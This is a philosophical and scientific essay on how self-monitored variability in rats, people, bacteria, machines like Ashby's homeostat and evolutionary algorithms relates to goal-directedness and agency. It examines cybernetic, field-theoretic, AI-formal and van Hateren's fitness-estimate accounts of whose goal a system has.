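In the analysis of single attempts, erratic movements could be causing the failures. Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky (2017) point out in *The Role of Variability in Motor Learning* that people who become more erratic for a while will also miss more often. Since successive movements tend to resemble each other, failures would then go together with erratic movements without causing them. This objection applies less to the comparison between high and low chances of reward, because the experimenters changed the chances.

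An experiment with random rewards avoids the problem. Van Mastrigt, Smeets and van der Kooij (2020), in *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, analysed the movements of 41 people who stood on a pressure-sensitive plate and tried to hit a target by leaning. The participants could see the target on a screen but not their own position. In the blocks with feedback, the computer rewarded half of the attempts at random, so erratic movements could not cause failures. The researchers left out two people who had noticed that the rewards were random. The others still changed their movements more after a failure than after a success.

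Searching after failure may not explain all of that difference. The movements varied less after a reward than in blocks without feedback, where people had no reason to explore. Manohar, Chong and colleagues (2015) propose that the brain can reduce its own noise with effort, and that the prospect of reward makes the effort worthwhile. On this view, people may be less precise when rewards are rare. Both processes could be at work, and they are hard to separate. One method is to subtract the variability after successes from the variability after failures, but van Mastrigt, van der Kooij and Smeets (2021), in *Pitfalls in quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, later found severe limitations in this method using simulations.

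Songbirds provide clearer evidence that a brain can add variability that helps it learn. Young zebra finches sing variable songs that become more regular as they learn. Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky describe experiments on LMAN, a brain region that sends signals to the circuit that produces the song. Silencing LMAN made the young birds' songs highly regular within half an hour, and destroying it stalled their learning. Adult males also sing less variably to a female than when alone, so variability falls when more is at stake. The circuits are less clear in mammals, but *Reinforcement regulates timing variability in thalamus* found that reward affected the variability of activity in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in two monkeys trained to produce intervals of 0.8 or 1.5 seconds.

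The largest body of data comes from rats. Dhawale, Miyamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability*, trained rats to make quick forelimb movements for a reward, and found that the movements became more variable when recent results were poor. According to Harvard OEB's *Predicting Evolution*, a news item from the university's biology department, the data covered about 3 million attempts, and the rats' variability depended on the last 10 to 15. In their 2021 paper, van Mastrigt and colleagues fitted a formula to the rats' exploratory variance:

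$$\sigma^2 = 19\,(1-\bar{R}^{\,0.7})^2$$

The performance estimate here is $\bar{R}$, a running average of recent results in which a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Each attempt moves the average 18% of the way towards the latest result. For a rat with an average of 0.5, the formula gives a variance of 2.8. One failure lowers the average to 0.41 and raises the variance to 4.1, while one success raises the average to 0.59 and lowers the variance to 1.8. Over a long run of failures, the variance approaches 19.

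Like van Hateren's model, the usual models of this kind of learning control only the spread of the random changes and give them no preferred direction. People seem to search less randomly. In *The sign of exploration during reward-based motor learning is not independent* (2025), van der Kooij, Smeets and colleagues had 61 people press with a stylus and find the right force using only feedback about success or failure. Three independent random forces can come in six orders, and the force rises twice or falls twice in only two of them, so purely random search should repeat the direction of the last change a third of the time. For 31 of the participants, the range of forces that counted as a success stayed fixed for each target. These participants repeated the direction 41% of the time after failures, which none of the four models the researchers simulated could reproduce. Some of the search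 was evidently directed, as when someone presses harder several times in a row.

Bad results also do not always increase variability. Roth et al. (2024), in *Punishment leads to greater sensorimotor learning but less movement variability*, found that people learned more with punishment than with reward, but varied their movements less.

### When failure is a reason to vary less

The one-fifth success rule, which engineers have used since the 1970s, reverses the link between success and variation. The German engineer Ingo Rechenberg developed it for evolutionary algorithms, computer programs that improve a design through random changes and selection. The simplest of these programs copies the current design, changes every number in the copy by a random amount, and keeps the better of the two. Under the rule, the program makes its random changes larger if more than a fifth of recent ones were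 improvements, and smaller if fewer than a fifth were.

Suppose a design has 100 settings and its distance from the ideal is 10. If each setting changes with a spread of 0.02, about 46% of the changes bring the design closer, but only by a tiny amount. With a spread of 0.5, fewer than 1% do, because changes that large nearly always overshoot in many settings at once. Progress is fastest with a spread of about 0.12, at which 27% of the changes succeed. As the design approaches the ideal, the best spread shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so a falling success rate is a sign that the changes have become too large. Rechenberg calculated a best success rate of 27% for this kind of problem and about 18% for one in which the design must move along a narrow corridor, and one fifth is a compromise between the two.

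Rechenberg's one-fifth rule depends on how often a change is an improvement, whereas van Hateren's rule depends on how good the present state is. Half of all small changes may improve a poor design, and an excellent design may have almost no room for improvement. Rechenberg's rule works well when small changes can still lead to a better state and the program can keep the old design whenever a change fails, since a failed change then wastes only the time it takes to test. Varying more when doing badly works well when nothing nearby is much better, or when staying the same is likely to be fatal. An organism whose surroundings have changed drastically may face both problems.

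Each rule can also fail badly. If a design is better than everything close to it but much worse than something further away, nearly all small changes fail. The one-fifth rule then makes the changes even smaller, and the program gets stuck. Van Hateren's rule would keep the changes large as long as the design scored badly, even if nothing better existed. If a heating system's boiler were too weak for a very cold day, a controller following his rule would keep making large changes to its settings and would lose the best ones available. The one-fifth rule is also a reason for caution about changing many traits at once. In the earlier example with ten traits, following it would mean a spread much smaller than 12 in each, even though the organism was doing badly.

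Rats appear to adjust how strongly they respond to failure. Dhawale and colleagues found a slower process that changes the effect of recent results according to how uncertain the rewards are. In *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, Dhawale describes a case in which the rats stopped adjusting their variability to recent performance, and their variability changed only over several thousand attempts. This adjustment makes sense because a failure may mean that it is time to search again if the rewarded movement often changes. In a stable task that the rat knows well, a failure is more likely to be an accident, and the best response is to repeat the same movement more precisely.

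| System | What it estimates | What varies | When it varies more | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Whether a magnet is within its limit | Connections between units | Outside the limit | Direct tests of a machine whose workings are known |
| Woodlouse | Dryness, or perhaps its own water loss | Amount of walking | In dry air | Good for the behaviour, but only one danger is involved |
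| *E. coli*, swimming | Whether concentrations are improving | Frequency of random turns | When conditions are not improving | Very good, from single cells to the signalling proteins |
| *E. coli*, mutating | Starvation or damage, perhaps | Mutation rate | Under stress, on most accounts | Disputed, both on the size of the rise and on why it evolved |
| Rats | Recent rate of reward | Forelimb movements | After poor results, except in some conditions | Strong, from about 3 million attempts |
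| People | Recent rewards | Reaching and leaning movements | After failures | Good for the effect, less clear on how much of it is search |
| One-fifth success rule | Share of changes that are improvements | Size of random changes | When successes are common | Calculations for simple problems and long use in engineering |

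## Goal-directedness as steering towards an end

On some views, whether a system has a goal depends only on what it does and how its parts make it do that. An observer can establish both without asking whether the system has a mind. If such a view is right, the homeostat may have a goal as surely as a dog does. But it is difficult to say which systems the view should exclude, because a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also seems to move towards an end.

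### Purpose as negative feedback

The cybernetic version of this view came out of wartime engineering. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project was not a success, as Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it, so a torpedo behaves actively and a thrown stone passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo's goal is contact with the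 ship. A clock has no such goal because its hands don't move towards a particular final position, although its maker built it for a purpose.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A torpedo that homes in on a ship qualifies because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before a signal could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. This definition avoids the old objection that purposes would require a future event to cause an earlier one, since the torpedo's rudder responds to its present error in course.

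Rosenblueth and colleagues also compared machines with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine whose feedback makes it overcorrect misses its target in the same way.

Self-monitoring systems do not fit this scheme well. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "random" as another word for purposeless, and in their examples the error determines which way the machine turns. In a self-monitoring system, the error affects only how large the random changes are likely to be. Suppose a setting is 8 units from its best value and moves 6 units up or down with equal chance, ending up either 2 or 14 units away. Its average distance is still 8, and its average squared distance has risen from 64 to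 100, so a single adjustment does not reduce the deviation even on average. But the system then makes small changes at 2 units and large ones at 14, so over time it stays longer near the best value. This is negative feedback only over many steps, if at all.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objects that the definitions are far too broad. He notes that a motionless object would count as behaving if the things around it moved, and that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A car that runs out of petrol beside an oak tree has reached a final condition with a definite spatial relation to the oak, and nothing in the definition prevents that from being the car's goal. Replying that the driver was going somewhere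 else brings in a human purpose, and Taylor doubts that anyone can identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly relying on one.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to the original paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and automatic controls steered it instead of a driver. They also denied that a machine's goal is simply its designer's, since a weapon could end up reliably killing people its designers never meant it to kill.

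Rosenblueth and Wiener proposed identifying a goal by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. A car that stalls beside an oak fails this test, because it would not stop beside the oak if the oak were moved. But the test is easy to pass. According to the Cambridge University Press book *Teleology*, they seem to have accepted even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

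### Goals that are never reached

If feedback consists of signals from the goal, it is hard to see how a system could have a goal that does not exist. Yet a man who feels around in a drawer for matches has a goal even if the drawer is empty. Taylor raised this problem in 1950, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it from 1959 onwards. *Teleology* discusses Scheffler's example of a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Even if the door never opens, the dog still seems to be pawing in order to get out.

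Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour may suit several goals. A cat crouching at a mousehole will catch a mouse if one appears, but it will also drink cream if its owner brings a bowl. Observers would not normally say it is waiting for cream. The problem is worst when the behaviour has no result. A baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it might want milk, play or a cuddle, and the crying alone does not determine which.

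A goal is hard to define by what would have happened in other circumstances. On such a definition, the dog's goal is to get out because it would have left if someone had opened the door. But if it is freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opens and stay, although getting out was its goal until then. One could require that the goal not change in the meantime, but then the definition of a goal would mention goals. Requiring "ideal" conditions has a similar problem, since one has to know the goal to decide which conditions are ideal.

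Others have proposed that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, the dial's position could represent the target temperature, even if the room never reaches it. *Teleology* reports the objection that a dial represents something only to the people who read it. A dial that merely causes the boiler to switch off at a certain temperature may not represent that temperature.

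A system's estimate of its own performance suggests a different answer. The homeostat has no representation of the setting it needs, but its switches keep stepping until the magnets are back within their limits. One could say that its goal is whatever condition would end the search, even if none of its 390,625 combinations of settings worked. This criterion handles failure better than it handles multiple goals. If someone puts a warm lamp beside the sensor of the coin-tossing thermostat, the tossing stops while the room stays cold. By this criterion, the device's goal was an acceptable sensor reading, not an acceptable room temperature. Van Hateren similarly says that the overall goal of organisms is a high estimate of their fitness rather than high fitness itself.

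### Persistence and plasticity

From the 1940s, philosophers and biologists looked for signs of goal-directedness that an experimenter could test without knowing how a system works inside. The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel were among those who settled on plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it changes its behaviour to compensate for obstacles.

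McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, illustrate the idea with a thrown ball and a bacterium. If a gust of wind deflects the ball, it does not return to its original path. A bacterium climbing a food gradient constantly strays but keeps moving, on average, towards more food, and it can do this from any starting point in the gradient.

Nagel made this more exact. He describes a system by the states of its parts, say A, B and C, and picks out some state G of the whole. Suppose a change in A would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards G if B or C then changes in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. For example, if a person drinks a lot of water, the kidneys excrete more, and the water content of the blood stays roughly the same. Directedness comes in degrees on this account, because some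 systems can compensate for a wider range of changes than others.

A marble in a bowl passes this test for goal-directedness, which is a problem. It rolls back when pushed up any side, and it reaches the bottom from any starting point inside the rim. One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only to a very small degree, since one push over the rim stops it from returning. Another is to require a negative feedback mechanism with something like a sensor, which the marble lacks.

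Nagel added a condition about independence. His example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any speed of the engine is compatible with any speed of the arms. They affect each other only because someone has linked them. The marble in the bowl, by contrast, has no such link to disconnect, because its position determines the force on it under the laws of motion.

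This condition may still be too broad. If a spring holds the marble in place, unhooking the spring makes its stretch and the marble's position as independent as the engine and the governor. Yet few people would say that hooking it up again gives the marble a goal. The 1943 requirement of active behaviour helps exclude this case, because the spring only returns the energy from the push, whereas the engine burns fuel.

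Self-monitoring systems pass the disconnection test. If one cut the wire between the heating controller's running score and the part that generates random shifts, any score could then occur with any amount of change. Biologists have broken a similar link in *E. coli*. Mutants that lack CheY, the protein that carries the signal from the receptors to the motors, swim without tumbling at any concentration.

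### Direction from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock use field theory to explain what makes persistence and plasticity possible. On this theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a much larger field that guides it wherever it strays. A torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads from a ship. If the torpedo drifts off course, it is still within the sound, which can direct it back.

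Babcock and McShea's favourite example is the dung beetle. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung rolls it in a straight line away from the pile, so that other beetles cannot steal it, and uses light from the sky to keep its direction. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle needs its eyes and brain to use the light, but Babcock and McShea point out in *Agency as Internal Control* that nothing in its brain could supply the direction by itself.

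They accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but not that it is an agent. To explain the difference, they compare a swimmer whom a current carries away from the shore with one who swims away from the shore to escape some noisy children. Both move in the same direction, but the second swimmer's own brain activity, which corresponds to wanting peace and quiet, guides her muscles. On this view, agency is guidance by fields inside the system, and it comes in degrees. *E. coli* has a little of it because it controls its own filaments, while the rock controls no part of itself.

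Random search is a hard case for field theory. Nothing around the homeostat carries information about which combination of settings is stable. The surroundings affect whether a given combination works, but the machine registers only success or failure, and it changes its settings until the failure stops. Babcock and McShea argue that guidance from within would be fragile, but they have in mind a beetle with a built-in map or a fixed sequence of steps, which a single knock could make useless. Trial and error does not have that weakness. One could call the pattern of working and failing settings a field, but the theory would then amount to little more than the claim that a system's surroundings affect how well it does.

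An overall fitness estimate, if organisms have one, might suit the theory better. Van Hateren thinks it would be spread across the cell's chemistry and influence many smaller processes. That is close to what Babcock and McShea mean by an inner field, so they could count such an organism as an agent without relying on van Hateren's argument about randomness.

### Gathering where change is slow

Van Hateren connects goals directly with variability. In his simulation of body size, the population gathered in a comb-like pattern at the types with smaller mutations, although these types were no fitter than the rest. He still calls the function controlling the mutations an implicit goal of the organism and its lineage, because it influences their future heredity in a directed way.

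The effect is moderate with the spreads he used, 0.5 and 3.5. If one ignores fitness and rounds each mutation to the nearest whole type, about 32% of the offspring of a favoured type are of another type, and about 25% of the offspring of other types are of a favoured one. In the long run, the favoured types make up 44% of the population, although they are only 25% of the types. This tendency is both plastic and persistent, because the share approaches 44% wherever the population starts and would do so again if a disaster killed every organism of a favoured type.

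Ink that gathers in the cold zones of water behaves in much the same way. If gathering where movement is slow were enough for an implicit goal, the ink would have the goal of being cold. Nagel's condition excludes the ink, because no one could disconnect temperature from the random motion of molecules. The comb meets the condition, because van Hateren built in an arbitrary link between body size and mutation.

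A group of robots is a better counterexample. Chvykov and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, confined a few small robots in a ring. Each could flap its two arms but could travel only when robots pushed one another. When the arms repeated a suitable pattern of movements, the group settled into orderly "dances". The researchers explain this by rattling, a measure of how strongly and erratically an arrangement gets shaken. The group quickly leaves arrangements with a lot of rattling and stays longer in those with little, and the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially as its rattling rises.

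These robots run on their own power, and the group returns to its dances after a disturbance, so it meets the 1943 condition of active behaviour as well as the later criteria. But the group has no part that registers how well the arrangement is working and adjusts the shaking accordingly. The shaking simply results from the collisions. A self-monitoring system does have such a part. This is a real causal difference, but it does not explain why the comb's organisms should have a goal.

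Van Hateren also needs to explain why slow mutation should count for more than fast reproduction. He holds that ordinary Darwinian evolution produces only apparent goals. Yet fitter types also become common from many starting points, and do so again after a disturbance. He treats the two differently because the function controlling mutation belongs to the organism, whereas the environment and undirected mutations are beyond its control. But an organism's fitness also depends partly on its own type. Babcock and McShea, by contrast, think ordinary selection is enough for a goal. They discuss rails, a family of birds that repeatedly evolved flightlessness on the Aldabra atoll, and call this trend goal-directed but not agential, because the island's ecology directed it.

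Van Hateren thinks the comb is unlikely to evolve because organisms with it would waste resources on something that does not improve fitness, and that only control by estimated fitness would last. This may explain which goals persist over generations, but a goal can be real without lasting. A more promising difference is that an estimate can be wrong. An organism that cannot sense a toxin may estimate that it is doing well and keep its behaviour steady while it is dying. A large comb reduces mutation, but its size cannot be mistaken in this way because it is not an estimate of anything.

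If a system can be in error, it is much more natural to say that it has missed a goal. However, this assumes that fitness is the standard for judging the estimate. An engineer supplies the standard for a thermostat, but for an organism one has to show that something other than a biologist's interest supplies it.

### If actions had other effects

Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed more formal tests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. For instance, someone who wants hot water and learns that a plumber has swapped the hot and cold taps will turn the other tap. The paper's causal diagrams include a variable for how an action affects its outcome, and the test is whether changing that variable would change the policy.

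An ordinary thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone replaces the boiler with a cooling unit on the same switch. When the room falls to 19.5 °C, the switch closes and the room gets colder. The switch then stays closed, because its rule has not changed.

A single *E. coli* cell probably fails this test too. When conditions improve, its motors turn anticlockwise for longer, which normally prolongs the run. If anticlockwise rotation instead made the cell tumble and clockwise rotation made it run, improving conditions would cut its runs short, and it would drift away from food. The cell adapts to steady concentrations, but this only restores its usual balance between the two directions of rotation and does not reverse the link between improvement and anticlockwise rotation. A population might eventually pass the test if a mutant with the opposite link appeared and multiplied.

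The homeostat passes, as Ashby showed by reversing one of its connections twice. Each time, the machine found a setting that worked, although it had no model of what its currents did.

The clearest contribution of a performance estimate is to let a system replace a rule that has stopped working, even without information about why the rule failed or which rule would be better.

But the homeostat can't change the rule by which it searches for new connections. If someone rewired the relay so that the switch stepped while the magnet was within its limit and rested while it was outside, the machine would leave every good setting and stay in the first bad one. The same would happen to an organism in van Hateren's model if high estimated fitness increased its variability. People are limited in a similar way, since even someone who can learn to use swapped taps relies on ways of learning that can't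 all be open to revision at once.

Whether a system is goal-directed also depends on what counts as part of it. A thermostat does not qualify on its own, but it does together with its engineer, who would have wired the switch the other way round if they had known it would control a cooling unit.

### Agents, devices and frames of reference

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares how well two kinds of description explain a system's behaviour. A device description states directly what the system does in response to each input, and an agent description states what the system optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given the behaviour, and illustrates the method with an object moving in a simple grid world. This comparison is a formal counterpart to Daniel Dennett's distinction between physical and intentional explanations.

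Suppose an observer does not know about the coin in the coin-tossing thermostat. Every evening for ten days, someone sets its wiring at random, and every morning the wiring is right. If the device kept whatever wiring it was given, the chance of it being right on all ten mornings would be 1 in 1,024. If it were an agent that got the wiring right 95% of the time, the chance would be about 60%, more than 600 times as high. Even an observer who began by thinking it 100 times more probable that the device kept its wiring than that it was such an agent would now favour the agent by about 6 to 1.

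Then the observer opens the case and finds the coin-tossing component. The observer can now describe the thermostat as a device that tosses again every hour until the room is in range. This description predicts the ten successes just as well without mentioning a goal, so the agent description loses its advantage, although the thermostat has not changed. The method is a sensible way to decide how to predict something, but its result depends on which mechanisms the observer has thought of.

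Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of relativity is unavoidable, because one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. The frame includes choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what its goal is and what counts as adapting. The homeostat supports this view, at least for adapting. It passes the test of reversed effects if its policy is taken to be the set of connections, but fails if its policy is taken to be the rule for changing them.

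Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. That does not quite follow, because speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people can still measure a train's speed relative to the platform. The more serious worry is that frames of agency are much less constrained than frames of motion. An observer who may choose any goal could say that a rock has the goal of lying still and is achieving it.

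### Disagreement about thermostats

Recent writers mostly agree on how a thermostat works but disagree about what it lacks. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory, a Class II system has memory but follows fixed rules, and a Class III system changes its rules as a result of its own activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all of them are.

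They put thermostats in Class I, even those with an adjustable threshold. This is doubtful because a thermostat that switches on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C has a simple memory. At 20 °C the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. They also put "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although that is another name for the on/off kind. On their account neither class can contain agents, so this doesn't affect the conclusion about thermostats. The homeostat and the coin-tossing thermostat seem to belong in Class III, since both change their connections in response to the results of their actions.

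Both would fall well short of the standard in Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They require an agent to model the world, use the model to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably carry out the best one. They mention that a thermostat is a standard example of a "simple reflex agent" in artificial intelligence, but regard this as agency only in a broad and metaphorical sense. The homeostat tries out its settings instead of comparing them in advance. Van Hateren's simulated organisms with planning come closer, because they estimate the fitness a plan would bring before acting on it.

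Some of this disagreement is about words. Adlam and colleagues say there is no single correct notion of agency, and that they are interested in the kind people show when they deliberate. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, draw a similar distinction but use the word "goal-directed" more broadly. They accept that negative feedback gives thermostats a basic form of goal-directedness, but reserve human-like agency for systems that can model the outcomes of their possible actions.

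In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello also starts from feedback control, which he treats as the basic organisation of all agency. But he finds the first goal-directed agents among early lizard-like vertebrates and excludes bacteria. His disagreement with van Hateren, and with Babcock and McShea, is more than verbal, because all of them want to say where agency begins in living things.

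Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, identifies a different gap. Feedback explains how a system keeps to an active target, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter. Ferreira's minimum for an agent includes perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what is significant in the present situation. A thermostat with one target has nothing to weigh. An organism with an overall fitness estimate would do a little of this weighing, since hunger and danger would both affect the estimate. But the estimate would determine only how much the organism varies its behaviour, not whether it should look for food or hide.

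All these proposals add something to feedback to get an agent. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that this order is wrong. He holds that a goal must already belong to an agent, and that the cybernetic account fails because it tries to explain goals without one. If he is right, steering alone could not make the homeostat an agent, because the homeostat would already have to be one for its steering to have a goal.

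## Whose goal it is

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C because its owner turned the dial to 20. If the owner turns it to 15, the device keeps the room at 15 and works just as well. A bacterium swimming towards sugar seems different because nobody picked the sugar for it, and it starves without food. It is hard to explain this difference without assuming that living things are special.

### Serving a purpose and having one

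In a 1952 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose, as a tool does, and having one. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2023) describes Jonas's thought experiment in which a human pilot steers a torpedo. The pilot's purpose is to sink a ship, and the torpedo is her instrument. Suppose engineers replace her with a regulator that turns the rudder in response to signals from the ship. The torpedo may follow the same course, but Jonas saw no reason to think that the purpose had passed to the regulator, which is just another part, or to the torpedo as a whole.

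According to Jonas, the torpedo lacks need. An organism survives only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy, so it has something to lose, and that is why it acts as it does. He called this "needful freedom", because an organism holds itself apart from its surroundings but depends on them. A torpedo can sit in storage for years with no ship to chase without being deprived of anything.

Jonas also thought that physics could never reveal this difference. An observer who knew all the laws of physics, and nothing else, could follow every molecule in a cell without noticing that the cell was an individual with needs. People notice because they are alive and have needs themselves. Sachs agrees with Jonas that feedback does not explain purpose in organisms, but argues that more recent theories of biological organisation can explain it scientifically. Van Hateren also aims to explain purpose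 scientifically, but offers a different explanation.

A goal can be a system's own even if someone else put it there, though the torpedo might suggest otherwise. A mother may talk her son into studying medicine, and twenty years later the ambition can be entirely his. Evolution gave bears their hunger, but the hunger is still the bear's. So the fact that an engineer chose a machine's target doesn't show that the target could never become the machine's own.

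### Van Hateren's argument

Van Hateren agrees that feedback is not enough, and he thinks natural selection is not enough either. An Arctic fox looks as if something had designed it to keep warm, but selection only removed the foxes that froze. He builds his case for genuine goals over several papers, and it comes to this:

1. An organism's estimate of its own fitness steers how the organism changes, because the organism changes less when the estimate is high.
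2. Natural selection keeps the estimate roughly in line with actual fitness.
3. Selection works from outside and after the event, whereas the estimate works inside the organism and ahead of the outcome.
4. Therefore a high estimate is a genuine goal of the organism, and not just a result that an observer might mistake for one.

The first premise is more important than it seems. In his paper on biosemiotics, the study of signs and meaning in living things, van Hateren calls a high estimate a genuine goal because of this premise, and adds that this is so whatever the estimate represents.

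If that is so, the heating controller with its running score has a genuine goal too. But an engineer chose the score. So the first premise may help to show that a system has a goal, but not whose goal it is, which the other two premises have to show.

The second premise is plausible only in a loose form. Selection favours estimates that lead to useful amounts of change, and those aren't always the accurate ones. A hibernating hedgehog, for example, has no prospect of producing young that week. If its estimate followed its fitness at that moment, the formula from van Hateren's simulations would give its behaviour a spread of 9, compared with 0.5 for an animal that is doing well, and a hedgehog that thrashed about in winter would soon die. Van Hateren could answer that inherited responses take care of winter, or that the estimate takes in the coming year. But if the estimate takes in the coming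 year, selection has aligned it with something other than fitness as he defines it.

An individual's fitness estimate can also be wrong for its whole life. Mules are almost always sterile, yet van Hateren holds that they have a normal fitness estimate and therefore the usual functions. He also describes a polar bear in a tropical zoo, whose thick fur now harms it. Keeping warm still counts in the bear's estimate, so the fur's function is still to retain heat. He argues that goals which work against an organism's interests cannot last, because selection or learning will remove them. But that argument concerns the long run, and the mule has its goals now, with no descendants in which they could be corrected. Selection may explain why organisms have their goals, but the mule suggests that a goal can be an animal's own without serving its fitness at all.

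To support the third premise, van Hateren contrasts his loop with the spread of genes that raise the mutation rate. Selection favours those genes only after some carriers have happened to produce useful mutants. In his loop, an organism mutates more when it estimates that its own prospects are poor, so it responds before the resulting mutants succeed or fail. He admits that this is not real foresight, since the estimate relies on regularities that selection picked up in the past.

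But many evolved responses are internal and predictive without involving randomness. A birch stops growing and forms winter buds as the days get shorter, weeks before a hard frost. Van Hateren would class this as conventional control, which produces no genuine goals by itself. So being internal and predictive cannot distinguish genuine goals from apparent ones. In his theory, the control of randomness has to distinguish them, so the argument depends again on its first premise.

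He insists on randomness because he holds that no combination of cogwheels, however complex, can be a source of agency or meaning, since each cogwheel only passes on the motion it receives. This may be relevant to whether an organism is free, but it is less clear why it should affect who owns a goal. For example, a man who predictably visits his sister at three every Sunday still visits her for his own reasons.

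### From a goal to a value

Van Hateren also argues that if an organism has a goal and actively pursues it, the goal is important to the organism and so has value for it. In the paper on biological function, he equates this value with the strength of the organism's attraction to the goal.

Attraction of this kind is easy to measure and to produce artificially. The machine with ten settings described earlier spent 40% of its time in the good one. If an engineer made the machine a tenth as likely to leave that setting, the share would rise to 87%. By van Hateren's measure, the machine would then be much more strongly attracted to the good setting, but very few people would conclude that it valued the setting more. If van Hateren replied that the machine was never an agent and so had no values to strengthen, that would imply that strength of attraction is not what makes something a value.

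Van Hateren's criticism of other theories creates a further problem for his own. Biologists sometimes treat survival as an obvious goal of every organism. He objects that this tacitly assumes that existing is better than not existing, a judgement that does not apply to ordinary physical systems because they have no value to themselves. But he must likewise explain why a high estimate is better for the organism than a low one. By his own argument, he cannot answer that a high estimate leads to survival. He could answer that the organism tends to keep whatever raises the estimate, which is true but restates the first premise.

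If the loop were reversed, an organism would vary more when its estimate was high. It would leave good conditions quickly and linger in bad ones, and by the reasoning of the first premise, its goal would be a low estimate. It would soon die out, but we could not conclude from van Hateren's argument that it had been pursuing something bad *for it* unless we already counted survival as good.

One could accept that "value" here means only what the organism's own workings tend to preserve. This position is reasonable, and a bacterium may not be capable of having values in any stronger sense. But this sense is much weaker than the significance and importance van Hateren has in mind when he compares value to the meaning of an action or of life.

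### Past selection and a duplicate without a past

Because the second premise involves selection, van Hateren's view could be a version of an older one. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain biological functions by past selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today, whereas the noise contributed nothing. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because it comes from the same history. This selected-effects theory therefore provides a standard of success and failure that doesn't depend on a biologist's choice.

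Van Hateren objects that the past does not act directly on the present. Each physical state produces the next, and an organism's present state does not specify how it came about. A function can therefore have an effect of its own now only if something presently in the organism carries it. He rejects DNA as the carrier, because calling DNA a memory of past selection already assumes that it has a function. He proposes the estimate instead, which was shaped by selection but acts in the present. In his strict sense, a trait has a function only if the estimate registers how well the trait is performing.

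The two theories disagree about some cases. A mountain hare turns white in winter, which hides it against snow. On the selected-effects theory, concealment is the function of the white coat. If nothing in the hare registers how well the coat matches the ground, van Hateren has to say that concealment is a function only in biologists' explanations, not for the hare. He also allows an animal to acquire new functions by learning, without natural selection. So his view does not reduce to Millikan's and Neander's, although it relies on selection to explain where estimates come from.

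Millikan and van Hateren disagree most sharply about organisms with no history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact molecular copy of a man, called Swampman. On the selected-effects theory, Swampman's heart has no function, because nothing selected it. Millikan accepts that consequence, but van Hateren argues that Swampman has the same functions and goals as the original man, because he has the same estimator, controlling variability in the same way.

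He thinks that anyone who takes functions to be real causes in a purely natural world must agree with him. A defender of selected effects can deny that functions are real causes. A perfect forgery is physically identical to a genuine banknote, but only the banknote is money, because it came from the mint. That difference is not supernatural, although it does not affect how the paper burns or folds. In the same way, a function could be a fact about why hearts exist without being an extra cause inside the chest.

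Goals are harder for the historical view to explain than functions are. A hungry Swampman would walk to the nearest house and ask for food, and it would be odd to deny that he wanted food just because he had existed for only ten minutes. A goal of one's own should affect what one does now, and van Hateren's verdict seems better here.

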